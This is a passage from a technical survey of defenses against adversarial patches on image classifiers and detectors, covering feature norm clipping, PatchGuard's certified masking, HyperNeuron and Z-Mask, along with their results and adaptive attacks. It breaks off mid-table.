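| FNC | 92.7% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| FNC with DOA | 91.9% | 68.0% | 67.3% |

Adding clipping to the adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy by more than 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The two methods seem to complement each other. Clipping limits the length of a patch's vectors but not their direction, while training on simulated patches can change how the network responds to the pattern itself.

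### Settings and variations of the attack

A larger α leaves more of each clean image's features intact, so clean accuracy rises with α, but robust accuracy falls once α becomes too large. Yu and colleagues varied the number of FNC layers in ResNet-50, always keeping the one after the last block and spacing the others evenly. Like raising α, using fewer layers increased clean accuracy but, below a certain number, reduced robust accuracy. They recommend a fairly large number of layers and an α between 1.0 and 1.1.

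The best choice of α within that range depends on the network. On ResNet-50, α = 1.1 gave slightly higher clean and robust accuracy than α = 1.0. On MobileNet-V2, α = 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raised robust accuracy by three.

Robust accuracy also depended on the target class. With LaVAN on ResNet-50 and α = 1.0, it was 63.3% when the target was "water jug", 58.3% for "toaster", 57.5% for "black swan" and 55.7% for "paper towel". An attacker who does not care which wrong answer the network gives would pick the most effective class, so the lowest figure is the most relevant. The wide patches and single-image patches described earlier also lowered robust accuracy, to 55.4% and 50.6% respectively. Yu and colleagues varied these factors one at a time. An attacker can combine a favorable target, an elongated shape and a known image, which would probably lower accuracy further.

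Some images remain easy to attack even when clipping works as intended. Yu and colleagues show a picture of chocolate sauce that the defended network misclassified. They suggest that the sauce has too little texture to produce long feature vectors, so the patch's vectors determined the result even after clipping. In the 7 × 7 example, this would mean that each clean position held much less than one unit, so the patch had less evidence to outweigh.

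### What clipping does to the attacker's gradient

An attacker who optimizes a patch follows the gradient, which indicates how each small change to the patch would affect the class scores. To reach the patch's pixels, the gradient has to pass backward through every FNC layer. At a position whose vector the layer has clipped, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is approximately

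∂g_ij / ∂f_ij ≈ (αm / ‖f_ij‖) (I − P_ij)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P_ij projects a vector onto the direction of f_ij.

The fraction is the new length divided by the old one, so it is always less than 1. For the vector of length 48 in the 7 × 7 example, it is 2.16/48, or about 0.045, so the gradient passing through this position shrinks to at most 4.5% of its size.

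The matrix I − P_ij removes the part of the gradient that points along the feature vector. Lengthening a vector that is already clipped adds no evidence, because the layer cuts it back to the same length. Turning the vector toward the target class still adds evidence, until it points exactly along the target's weights.

The approximation leaves out one small term. A longer vector raises the mean, and with it the cap at every clipped position, so the exact derivative contains an additional matrix of size α/(hw) for each pair of positions. On a 7 × 7 map with α = 1.1, this size is 0.022, and Yu and colleagues treat it as zero. That is reasonable for a patch that controls one position, but the term lets large patches get around the cap. If a patch lengthens all nine vectors of a 3 × 3 block together, the contributions add up, and the total evidence grows at 20% of the rate without clipping.

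### Removing the weakness or hindering the search

Yu and colleagues interpret the smaller gradient as a sign that the patch has less influence. Their maps of the effective receptive field support this, since the region under the patch is clearly darker with FNC than without. However, a gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the current patch. A very different patch might be a much stronger attack, and an optimizer might never find it when the gradient is close to zero.

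FNC probably does more than make effective patches harder to find. The layer shortens vectors whenever the network classifies an image, no matter how the attacker found the patch. In the example, no patch with one position and less than 2,090 units can win, even if the attacker could try every possible patch. The layer is also differentiable, so the attack used the true gradient of the defended network. A smaller gradient alone would not seriously hinder the attack, because many optimizers rescale their steps.

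The flat direction is more of a concern. Without clipping, the easiest way to strengthen a patch is to make its feature vectors longer. With FNC, extra length has almost no benefit once a vector reaches the cap, although much longer vectors could still make the attack succeed. An optimizer can therefore stop at a local optimum that is much weaker than the best possible patch.

A result from object detection suggests that the gradients remain useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues optimized patterns for simulated clothes and tested them on Faster R-CNN with FNC. The AP for people was 7.59% with a pattern made for the undefended detector and 0.91% with one made through the clipping layers. If clipping had mainly hidden the gradient, the pattern made without it could have been stronger. The clothes covered much more area than a 5% patch, so this does not settle the question for small patches.

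### How strong the attack was

The reported 59.5% is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and the main text of Yu and colleagues' paper gives neither the number of optimization steps nor the number of starting patches. For comparison, the original experiments in *LaVAN* (2018) allowed up to 10,000 steps for each patch, which covered 2% of the image and was optimized for one image at one position. Even against an undefended Inception-V3, 9% of the attempts failed to make the target the top class. An attack on a defended network with flat directions may well require more steps.

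*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* also tested FNC in a 2024 comparison of several patch defenses, using 5% patches and adaptive versions of the same two attacks. The tests used 512 images that the undefended network classified correctly. With FNC, Inception-v3 was 91.0% accurate on the clean images, 61.3% under the original attack and 64.8% under LaVAN.

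These figures are in effect lower than those of Yu and colleagues, although they look slightly higher, because the selection of images differed. Yu and colleagues counted all images, including those that the network gets wrong without any attack. Relative to the 77.9% that the undefended Inception-V3 classified correctly, their robust accuracies come to at most about 76%. The difference could be due to the attack, the setting of α or the kind of patch, since patches made for single images are harder to stop. The retest also ran only 100 steps per attack, which left even the undefended network with 8.2% accuracy under LaVAN. A longer attack would probably lower the scores with FNC as well.

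In the same tests, FNC helped little on Swin-S, a vision transformer. Accuracy under the two attacks was only 6.3% and 7.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.5% without a defense. FNC was designed for convolutional networks, where a patch's effect stays near the patch. Attention can carry that effect to distant tokens, so the attack depends less on a few very long vectors.

FNC also did little against an attack that searches for the best place to put a realistic sticker. It raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 39.8% to 46.5% but lowered that of FaceNet, a face recognition network, from 42.8% to 39.3%. A likely explanation is that such stickers produce few very long vectors, so the layer clips little at the sticker but still weakens the features of the face.

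### Feature norm suppressing

Under FNC, a vector far above the cap ends up with the same length as one just above it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this rule with feature norm suppressing (FNS), which makes the new length of a vector above the cap a non-increasing function of its old length. The new length can stay constant, as with clipping, or decrease as the old length increases.

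The code repository *FNS*, by jschenthu, contains three versions. FNS-C is plain clipping, and its thresholds of 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.2 for CIFAR-10 match the earlier values of α. The script names indicate that FNS-E reduces the length along an exponential curve and FNS-G along a Gaussian curve. In both, a second parameter controls how fast the length falls, and it is set to 1.5 for FNS-E and 2.0 for FNS-G.

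The 7 × 7 example shows how a falling curve can suppress a small patch more strongly than clipping. Suppose, for illustration, that the layer first cuts a vector to the cap of 1.1 times the mean, then halves the result for each additional multiple of the cap in the vector's original length. A vector three times as long as the cap would end up at a quarter of the cap. A patch covering nine positions would then need about 320 units at each, compared with 17.6 under clipping, and a patch covering one position would need more than 10¹⁶ units. Raising the mean no longer helps a small patch, because its vectors move so far above the cap that the layer reduces them to almost nothing.

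Raising the mean helps a large patch more than a small one, because a large patch's vectors can never be much longer than the mean. If 16 of the 49 positions hold very long vectors of equal length, each is only about three times the mean length, however long it is. The falling curve then reduces them much less than it reduces a small patch's vectors, so its advantage over plain clipping is smaller.

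On clean images, a falling curve can do more harm than clipping. Clipping keeps the strongest vectors at least as long as all others, while a falling curve can make an object's most distinctive vectors shorter than those of the background. This may be why the falling versions use slightly higher thresholds. On ImageNet the threshold is 1.15 for FNS-E and 1.13 for FNS-G, and on CIFAR-10 it is 1.25 for both.

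The repository also applies FNS to an object detector, with patches that cover 8% of each image from Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labeled objects. The thresholds are considerably higher for the detector, at 1.35 for FNS-C and 1.4 for the other two. A detector has to find small objects from the few positions they occupy, so it depends more on local vectors that stand out. A higher threshold preserves more of these vectors, but it also lets a patch keep longer ones.

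## PatchGuard: bounding and masking local evidence

FNC's robust accuracy has been measured only against particular attacks. PatchGuard, which Xiang and colleagues first posted in 2020, can prove for some images that no patch up to a stated size changes the network's prediction. The proof relies on a network in which a patch can affect only a known number of positions, and on robust aggregation of the evidence from all positions.

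### Combining values that an attacker may have changed

Suppose seven values of local evidence are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and an attacker replaces one of the 2s with 1,000 or 1,000,000.

| Rule | Clean list | One value is 1,000 | One value is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 144.6 | 142,858.9 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum without the largest and smallest values | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Sum with each value clipped to the range 0 to 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

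An attacker who controls one value can move the mean by any amount. The median stays within the range of the clean values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the list. A trimmed sum is safe if it drops at least as many values at each end as the attacker controls. With clipping, each controlled value can move the sum by at most the width of the range, which is 4 here, so the damage grows with the number of controlled values but not with their size. Clipping needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a value of −1,000 would otherwise drag the sum down.

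Xiang and colleagues mention the median and the trimmed mean as possible rules, and some defenses for vision transformers use medians. PatchGuard uses a variant of the trimmed sum. The positions a patch controls lie next to each other, so PatchGuard drops one connected block of positions instead of the largest individual values.

### Limiting how many positions a patch can touch

ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so a patch can influence nearly every position at least slightly. Xiang and colleagues measured the share of positions whose local evidence favored a wrong class. On ImageNet, patches covering 3% of the image raised this share from 59.9% to 84.4%. The patches switched only about a quarter of the positions to a wrong class, but the evidence at some of them was so large that the network misclassified almost every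 image.

PatchGuard's main version uses BagNet-17, a variant of Brendel and Bethge's network in which each feature vector depends only on a 17 × 17 pixel square. It has nearly the same structure as ResNet-50 but replaces many 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which ignore neighboring positions. Unlike the effective receptive field, the square is a strict limit, so changing a pixel outside it has no effect on the vector.

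Let p be the width of the patch in pixels, r the width of the receptive field, and s the distance between the centers of neighboring receptive fields. Along one axis, a patch can touch at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

positions, where the brackets mean rounding up. A receptive field overlaps the patch if it starts at any of p + r − 1 consecutive pixels, and a new field starts every s pixels. For BagNet-17, r is 17 and s is 8. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image, which gives w = 48/8 = 6. The patch can touch at most 6 × 6 of the map's 26 × 26 positions, or about 5%.

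### The masking rule

PatchGuard carries out these steps separately for each class:

1. Compute the evidence for the class at every position and set negative values to zero.
2. Slide a window of w × w positions over the map and find the place where it contains the most evidence.
3. Remove the evidence in that window and add up the rest.

PatchGuard predicts the class with the largest remaining sum. By default, it masks every image, whether or not the image contains a patch, and the masked window can be in a different place for each class.

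In a small example, a single row has eight positions, and a patch can touch two neighboring ones. The true class is "dog" and the attacker wants "cat". The patch controls positions 3 and 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Plain sum | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clean | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 17 |
| Cat, clean | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
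| Dog, attacked | 3 | 2 | −50 | −50 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −83 | 10 |
| Cat, attacked | 1 | −2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 200 | 3 |

With a plain sum, the attack succeeds easily. Under PatchGuard, the cat window removes the two values of 100, leaving a total of 3. PatchGuard sets the dog's two values of −50 to zero, and the dog window removes a pair of values totaling 7 elsewhere in the row, leaving 10.

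Weakening the patch's cat evidence would not help the attacker either. To make the window land somewhere else, the attacker would have to keep the total cat evidence at positions 3 and 4 to at most 1, the total for the best clean pair outside the patch. The window would then remove at least as much evidence as the patch added, so the cat's score still could not exceed 3.

### Why the rule gives a guarantee

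The same reasoning works for any image. Consider a wrong class and the w × w block of positions that contains everything the patch can touch. Let t be the evidence for that class outside the block, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence inside it. PatchGuard removes the window with the most evidence, e'. The patch's own block is one of the candidates, so e' is at least e. What remains is

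t + e − e' ≤ t

No patch can therefore raise a wrong class above the evidence that the clean image already contains outside the block.

A patch can at most reduce the true class's evidence in the block to zero. PatchGuard's mask then removes the window with the most remaining evidence for that class. The sum of the evidence left is a lower bound on the true class's score.

This second bound depends on clipping negative values to zero. The mask removes the highest evidence, so it would leave a large negative value in place. Without clipping, the dog's score in the example would be −90 and the model would predict cat. Clipping still lets a patch erase evidence for the true class, but prevents it from subtracting from the evidence elsewhere. The proof needs no upper limit because the mask removes large positive values. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clipping lowered BagNet-17's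 clean accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

To certify an image, PatchGuard compares the true class's lower bound with each wrong class's upper bound for every possible location of the block. If the lower bound is never smaller than the upper bound, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer. In the example, the dog's lower bound is between 10 and 12 for all seven locations, and the cat's upper bound is between 3 and 5, so the image is certified. The check uses only the clean image and never constructs a patch.

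Certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass the check, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The check requires the true label and an image known to be clean, so a defender can use it to evaluate a model but not to certify its prediction on a new image.

An image can be easy to classify and still fail the check, because the true class may lose the evidence in two windows, one covered by the patch and one removed by the mask. Suppose the evidence for "dog" is 6 units at each of three adjacent positions and zero elsewhere. On the clean image, "dog" would keep 6 units after masking and beat "cat". If a patch covered two of the three positions, the mask would then remove the evidence at the third.

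PatchGuard can also be set to mask the window only when it holds more than a share T of the class's evidence. This weakens the guarantee, since a patch that stays just under the threshold can raise a wrong class's evidence to t/(1 − T). On ImageNette with 2% patches, T = 0.6 raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5% but cut certified accuracy from 86.7% to 38.7%. Always masking is the better choice there because it barely lowers accuracy on clean images. When Xiang and colleagues removed a 6 × 6 window at each possible position in turn, BagNet-17's average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

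### Comparison with clipping alone

Clipped BagNet, a slightly earlier defense, also uses small receptive fields but only limits the local evidence u, by replacing it with

tanh(0.05u − 1)

This function always lies between −1 and 1. It turns evidence of 20 into 0 and evidence of 100 into 0.999. At each position a patch controls, a wrong class can lead the true class by at most 2. If the patch touches k positions, Clipped BagNet therefore certifies an image when the true class leads by more than 2k in total over the remaining positions. For a 6 × 6 block, the lead has to exceed 72.

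This rule still counts a patch's evidence up to the limit, while PatchGuard removes that evidence or an equal amount. Suppose both methods clip the evidence to the range from 0 to c. With clipping alone, a patch can add up to kc units to a wrong class. With masking, the wrong class gains nothing, but the true class loses its best remaining window, which holds at most kc units. Masking is therefore never worse for certification on the same clipped values. It helps most when the true class has moderate evidence at many positions, so no single window contains much of it.

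Clipping alone also requires a compromise, because a low limit restrains the patch but reduces the clean accuracy of networks with small receptive fields. On ImageNette, clipping evidence to between 0 and 5 lowered clean accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9% for BagNet-17, but only from 99.6% to 99.0% for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues explain that only a few positions in a BagNet favor the correct class, and these need large values to outweigh the others. PatchGuard can leave those values unclipped.

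Another early defense, de-randomized smoothing, classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and picks the class with the most votes. It certifies an image if the leading class is ahead by more than twice the number of votes a patch can change. This test ignores where the votes come from. Suppose eleven strips in a row vote right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, and a patch can change three adjacent votes. The true class leads 8 to 3, a margin of 5, but certification requires more than 6. However, any three adjacent strips include one that is already wrong, so the patch can change only two correct votes and the true class still wins 6 to 5. PatchGuard's check accounts for location and certifies this case.

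### Results on ImageNet

In the 2020 tests, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at every patch size. The table gives certified accuracy for square patches anywhere in the image. PatchGuard's clean accuracy varies slightly because a larger assumed patch requires a larger window.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
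|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchGuard with strips | 43.0–44.1% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Masking accounts for only part of PatchGuard's lead over Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues also trained their network with a mask over the region with the most evidence for the true class, so that its evidence was spread more widely. With ordinary training, PatchGuard's certified accuracy for 2% patches was 13.3%, about half the 26.0% in the table.

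Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that, for 2% patches, the guarantee covered 47.6% of the images that PatchGuard classified correctly. They count the other 52.4% as open to attack, which is cautious, since failing the check does not mean that a successful patch exists. The guarantee covered more images when the correct class only had to be among the five highest-scoring classes, and certified accuracy was then 52.9%.

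Later defenses improved greatly on these figures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy for 2% patches. It masks the image itself and compares the resulting predictions, so it works with any classifier, but the classifier must still recognize partly covered images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic sign images with two different networks, and that training the networks on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%.

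*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher 75.5% on ImageNet, but its guarantee looks doubtful. Exactly k of its masks cover any patch, and its rule accepts a class if exactly k masked images produce it. If a patch let one more masked image produce the true class, the count would no longer be k, and the rule would return the majority class, which could be wrong.

### What the guarantee costs

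Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the network, not the mask. On ImageNet, the undefended ResNet-50 reached 76.1% clean accuracy and the undefended BagNet-17 only 56.5%, because a 17 × 17 square often shows too little of an object to identify it. Masking lowered clean accuracy by about two more points. These losses also limit certified accuracy, which can never exceed clean accuracy.

Larger receptive fields improve recognition but let a patch touch more positions. On ImageNette with 2% patches, the two effects nearly cancel:

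| Receptive field | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| 17 × 17 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 33 × 33 | 96.3% | 86.0% |

The defender must also assume a maximum patch size, and the proof does not cover larger patches. Overestimating the size reduces accuracy only modestly. On ImageNette, a window large enough for 4.5% patches lowered certified accuracy against 1% patches from 89.0% to 86.0%, and clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.6%. But Zhou and colleagues note that other researchers have called the guarantee "brittle" because a suitable size is hard to determine. The shape matters too, since a long, narrow patch needs a window with different proportions.

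Several separate patches are harder to mask, because one window can cover them all only if they lie close together. Xiang and colleagues suggest removing the highest individual values instead, but this takes more evidence away from the true class and lowers certified accuracy. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a related defense for object detectors, notes that PatchGuard's masking has only limited robustness to multiple patches. It uses clipping by default, which limits the damage from each position the attacker controls, wherever it lies.

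PatchGuard's guarantee does not hold on an ordinary network with a large receptive field. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 image is about 50 pixels wide. With ResNet-50's receptive field of 483 pixels and a spacing of 32 pixels, the formula gives a window 17 positions wide, but the final map is only seven positions wide, so a valid window would remove the entire map. Yu and colleagues used a 4 × 4 window instead. The patch can still slightly influence positions outside that window, so their results for PatchGuard on ResNet-50 carry no guarantee.

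## Z-Mask: locating patches by their excess activation

PatchGuard needs a network with small receptive fields, and feature norm clipping shortens long vectors in every image, even clean ones. Other defenses keep an ordinary pretrained network and intervene only when its activations exceed the level recorded on clean images. HyperNeuron (2021) uses this excess to flag an image. Z-Mask also locates the patch and covers it.

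### HyperNeuron

*Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperNeuron, which is designed to detect any attack that works on many images, whether a patch or faint noise. The defender picks one layer. Each channel of that layer's feature map is a grid containing one entry of the feature vector at every position. HyperNeuron reduces each grid to its mean or standard deviation. It computes the normal average and spread of that statistic from a set of clean images. For a new image, it computes a z-score for every channel, the distance from the normal average in standard deviations. It then averages the highest z-scores and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

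On ResNet-50, the standard deviation in the last block worked best against patches, perhaps because a large activation at one position raises the standard deviation more than the mean. For example, if a 7 × 7 channel has the value 1 everywhere and a patch raises one position to 50, the mean rises from 1 to 2 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 7.

Co and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 for patches that covered at least 8% of the image and at least 0.8 for patches that covered 4%. They then combined two detectors, one for noise and one for patches, each set to flag 5% of clean images. With this defense, 11.1% of patched images passed unflagged and fooled the network, compared with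 88.7% without a defense. The share of clean images that the system both accepted and classified correctly fell from 76.1% to 72.9%. The check took less than a millisecond per image.

HyperNeuron summarizes each channel over all positions, which loses the patch's location, so it can reject an image but cannot help the network process it correctly. That may be enough for a filter on uploaded pictures, but a car cannot discard every frame that shows a patched billboard. HyperNeuron's adaptive test also used faint noise instead of patches. The noise, optimized to keep channel means near the clean baseline, regained 53% of its original success rate on average.

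### How Z-Mask scores each position

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, designed Z-Mask for segmentation models and object detectors. It computes a z-score at every position instead of one per channel:

z = (h − μ) / σ

Here h is the activation of one channel at one position, and μ and σ are that channel's mean and standard deviation over 500 clean images. The same activation can be normal in one channel and extreme in another. For example, an activation of 5 has a z-score of 0.5 in a channel with μ = 4 and σ = 2, but a z-score of 6 in a channel with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5.

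High z-scores also occur at isolated positions in clean images, while a patch raises a whole connected region. Z-Mask separates the two by averaging the z-scores over windows of decreasing size. Leaving out the steps that resize the maps, stage i computes

a_i = P_i(z) ⊙ a_(i−1) / max |a_(i−1)|

where P_i averages over the i-th window and a_0 is 1 everywhere. Large windows find broad regions with many high scores, and each smaller window sharpens the outline within them.

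The following row of nine positions comes from one channel with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Position 2 holds an isolated spike, and positions 6 to 8 hold a patch. The first window covers three positions and the second covers one. Values beyond the ends of the row count as zero.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
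| z-score | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After the first stage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After the second stage | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The spike and the patch start with the same z-score of 6. After two stages the spike falls to 2, while the patch keeps values of 4, 6 and 4. Z-Mask then averages the absolute values over all channels to get one heatmap per layer. On 100 street scenes, Rossolini and colleagues compared this cascade with single windows of several sizes and with no averaging. The cascade always produced the masks that overlapped best with the true patch.

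### From heatmaps to a mask

Z-Mask merges heatmaps from several layers into two by taking the maximum at each position. The shallow heatmap H_S comes from early layers, and the deep heatmap H_D includes later ones. Early layers outline regions precisely, but harmless objects also stand out there. In later layers the harmless objects mostly fade, while the patch's excess activation grows and its outline blurs. This growth agrees with the measurements on ResNet-50, where the patch's effect relative to clean features roughly tripled from the first stage to the last.

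To combine the two, Z-Mask uses a smooth version of a threshold:

T(u) = sigmoid(w₂ · tanh(w₁u + b₁) + b₂)

With suitable parameters, T is close to 0 for low u and close to 1 for high u. One such function, T₁, turns the deep heatmap into a region of interest. A second, T₂, turns the shallow heatmap within that region into a soft mask:

M̃ = T₂(H_S ⊙ T₁(H_D))

Suppose a patch and a bright road sign both reach 0.9 in the shallow heatmap, but T₁ gives 0.95 at the patch and 0.05 at the sign. The products are 0.86 and 0.05, so T₂ can keep the patch and drop the sign.

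The last step decides whether to intervene at all. Z-Mask computes the average of H_S ⊙ H_D, weighted by the mask:

d = Σ (H_S ⊙ H_D ⊙ M̃) / Σ M̃

If d is above a threshold λ₀, Z-Mask sets every pixel with M̃ > 0.5 to zero, and the network processes the masked image. Otherwise, Z-Mask leaves the image unchanged. Harmless images therefore usually stay intact, but a false alarm can erase a real object entirely.

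The two threshold functions have only eight parameters between them. Rossolini and colleagues fitted these on 500 training images containing patches with known outlines, then chose λ₀ from the scores of clean and patched images. They weakened the activations of some training patches to imitate printed ones. Z-Mask therefore learns from examples of attacks, but it can memorize far less about them than a neural network trained to find patches.

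### Results with digital patches

The segmentation tests used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs of 1024 × 2048 pixels. The patches measured 150 × 300, 200 × 400 or 300 × 600 pixels, or about 2%, 4% and 9% of the image. The mIoU score excluded the pixels under the patch. The detection tests used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with square patches 100, 150 or 200 pixels wide. All these patches were optimized without regard to the defense.

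The table gives the results for the largest patches, with mIoU for the first three networks and mAP for the other three. The random patch has the same size but no optimized pattern, so it shows how much a network's score drops just because something covers part of the scene. MaskNet is a separate neural network trained to mask patches.

| Network | No patch, undefended | No patch, Z-Mask | Random patch, undefended | Attack, undefended | Attack, Z-Mask | Attack, MaskNet |
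|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.653 | 0.220 | 0.621 | 0.535 |
| ICNet | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.430 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| DDRNet | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.308 | 0.164 | 0.300 | 0.289 |
| SSD | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.113 |
| RetinaNet | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.305 | 0.212 |

BiSeNet shows the largest gain, from 0.220 to 0.621. That is close to the 0.653 it reached with a random patch, so Z-Mask undid nearly all of the damage caused by the adversarial pattern. The attack had also lowered BiSeNet's score the most. In his thesis, Rossolini traces this weakness to blocks in the middle of the network that average over the whole image, which carry a patch's effect to distant pixels.

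Medium patches hurt Faster R-CNN slightly more than large ones, lowering its mAP to 0.140. Z-Mask raised it to 0.302. On RetinaNet, and with the smallest patches on all three detectors, the attack did hardly more harm than a random patch, so those results are weak evidence for the defense. Even with Z-Mask, DDRNet scored 0.07 lower under attack than with a random patch, and MaskNet protected it about as well as Z-Mask did.

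Z-Mask, HyperNeuron and an earlier detector by the same group all flagged every patch in these tests. Z-Mask's only advantage over HyperNeuron here was in locating and covering the patch.

### Results with printed patches

To test physical attacks, Rossolini and colleagues used APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs, each containing a printed patch. They kept the settings from the digital tests and used 1,000 COCO images as the clean comparison. On Faster R-CNN, Z-Mask had an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.975 for HyperNeuron and 0.960 for the earlier detector. On RetinaNet, the figures were 0.987, 0.980 and 0.953. They left out SSD because it shrinks its input so much that only a few pixels of each patch remain.

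These scores are high, but the clean and patched images come from different collections. Differences in cameras, scenes or lighting could therefore have helped all three detectors. Photographs of the same scenes with and without the patch would have been a stricter test. The AUC also measures only the alarm, not how well the detectors found objects after masking.

### Attacks on the mask and on the alarm

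Every step of Z-Mask up to the soft mask is differentiable, so an attacker can optimize a patch through it. Rossolini and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks of this kind. The Mask-Attack rewards errors in the mask, so that the patch stays uncovered or the mask hides other parts of the scene. The Flag-Attack tries to push d below λ₀, so that Z-Mask does not intervene. Both attacks minimize

(1 − α) · L_evade + α · L_adv

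where L_adv falls as the damage to the segmentation rises and L_evade falls as evasion succeeds. The weight α ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with α = 1 giving an ordinary patch.

On DDRNet, neither attack lowered the defended network's mIoU more than ordinary patches did. When the Flag-Attack completely suppressed the alarm, the patch no longer did noticeable damage. The Mask-Attack did more harm to MaskNet at some values of α. Rossolini and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to reduce the excess activation to get past Z-Mask, "thus inevitably yielding less effective attacks".

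Testing on DDRNet favors the defense, since ordinary patches did less damage to it than to BiSeNet or ICNet. An attacker targeting BiSeNet could weaken a patch much more and it would still be harmful.

The form of the Flag-Attack's loss also matters. Its evasion term is the negative of a cross-entropy, and its slope with respect to d is

1 / (1 + e^(d − λ₀))

The slope is 0.007 when d is 5 above the threshold and 0.993 when it is 5 below. The term therefore has the most influence on the patch after it has already escaped detection, and almost none while it is clearly being detected. Such a loss tends to produce patches that are either caught or needlessly weak, which is the pattern in the results. The Mask-Attack has a similar problem, because the tanh and sigmoid functions flatten out where activations are strongest. How much this weakened the attacks depends on the typical size of d. A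 better attack would lower d to just under λ₀ and then optimize only for damage.

### Penalizing the activations directly

Another experiment by Rossolini and colleagues avoids these flat functions. The attack minimizes

(1 − β) · L_OZ + β · L_adv

where L_OZ measures the excess activation itself. With β = 1 the result is an ordinary patch, and lower values put more weight on keeping activations normal. They made ten large patches for DDRNet with β from 0.1 to 1. As β fell, both the excess activation and the damage fell. Z-Mask detected the weaker patches better than HyperNeuron did, and the defended network had a higher mIoU than with the other defenses at almost all values of β.

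Rossolini's thesis reports the same trade-off for the group's earlier detector, which adds up the excess activation in a single layer. On ICNet, he set the alarm threshold to separate clean images perfectly from patches with β = 0.8. The detector then caught patches with β of 0.8 or more but missed most of those with lower β, which did less damage. At low β, patches did about as little damage as random ones.

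In a test with a printed patch, the detector raised the alarm in two of five video frames. In the frames it missed, the patch did less damage, changing the labels of fewer than 15% of the pixels outside it. That share is small, but a distant pedestrian takes up far less of a street scene, so the mislabeled pixels could still include one.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *ScaleCert*, had independently found a similar trade-off in a classifier. They optimized a universal "toaster" patch against ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images and added a penalty on the first layer's outputs. Their detector looked for a small window containing more than 90% of the layer's strongest activations. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.01, the detection rate fell to 82.1%, while the attack's success rate fell much further, to 7.9%.

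The trade-off is more credible because it also appears with a different task, network and detector. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the detection rate also counts clean images that the detector correctly left alone. If half the images were clean and the detector left all of them alone, it would have found only 64% of the patches.

As printed, the penalty formula also sums all of the first layer's convolution outputs, including negative values, instead of singling out the strong, concentrated activations that the detector detects. Because convolution is linear, this sum is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values, so the penalty mainly shifts the patch's colors. An attack that penalized only the strong, concentrated activations might have lost less of its effect.

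### How far the trade-off extends

These experiments show that hiding activations weakened the patches that researchers tried. They do not show that every hidden patch is weak, for a reason that lies partly in the method. Adding two goals with fixed weights can skip good compromises. Suppose only three patches exist:

| Patch | Damage | Excess activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
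| C | 0 | 0 |

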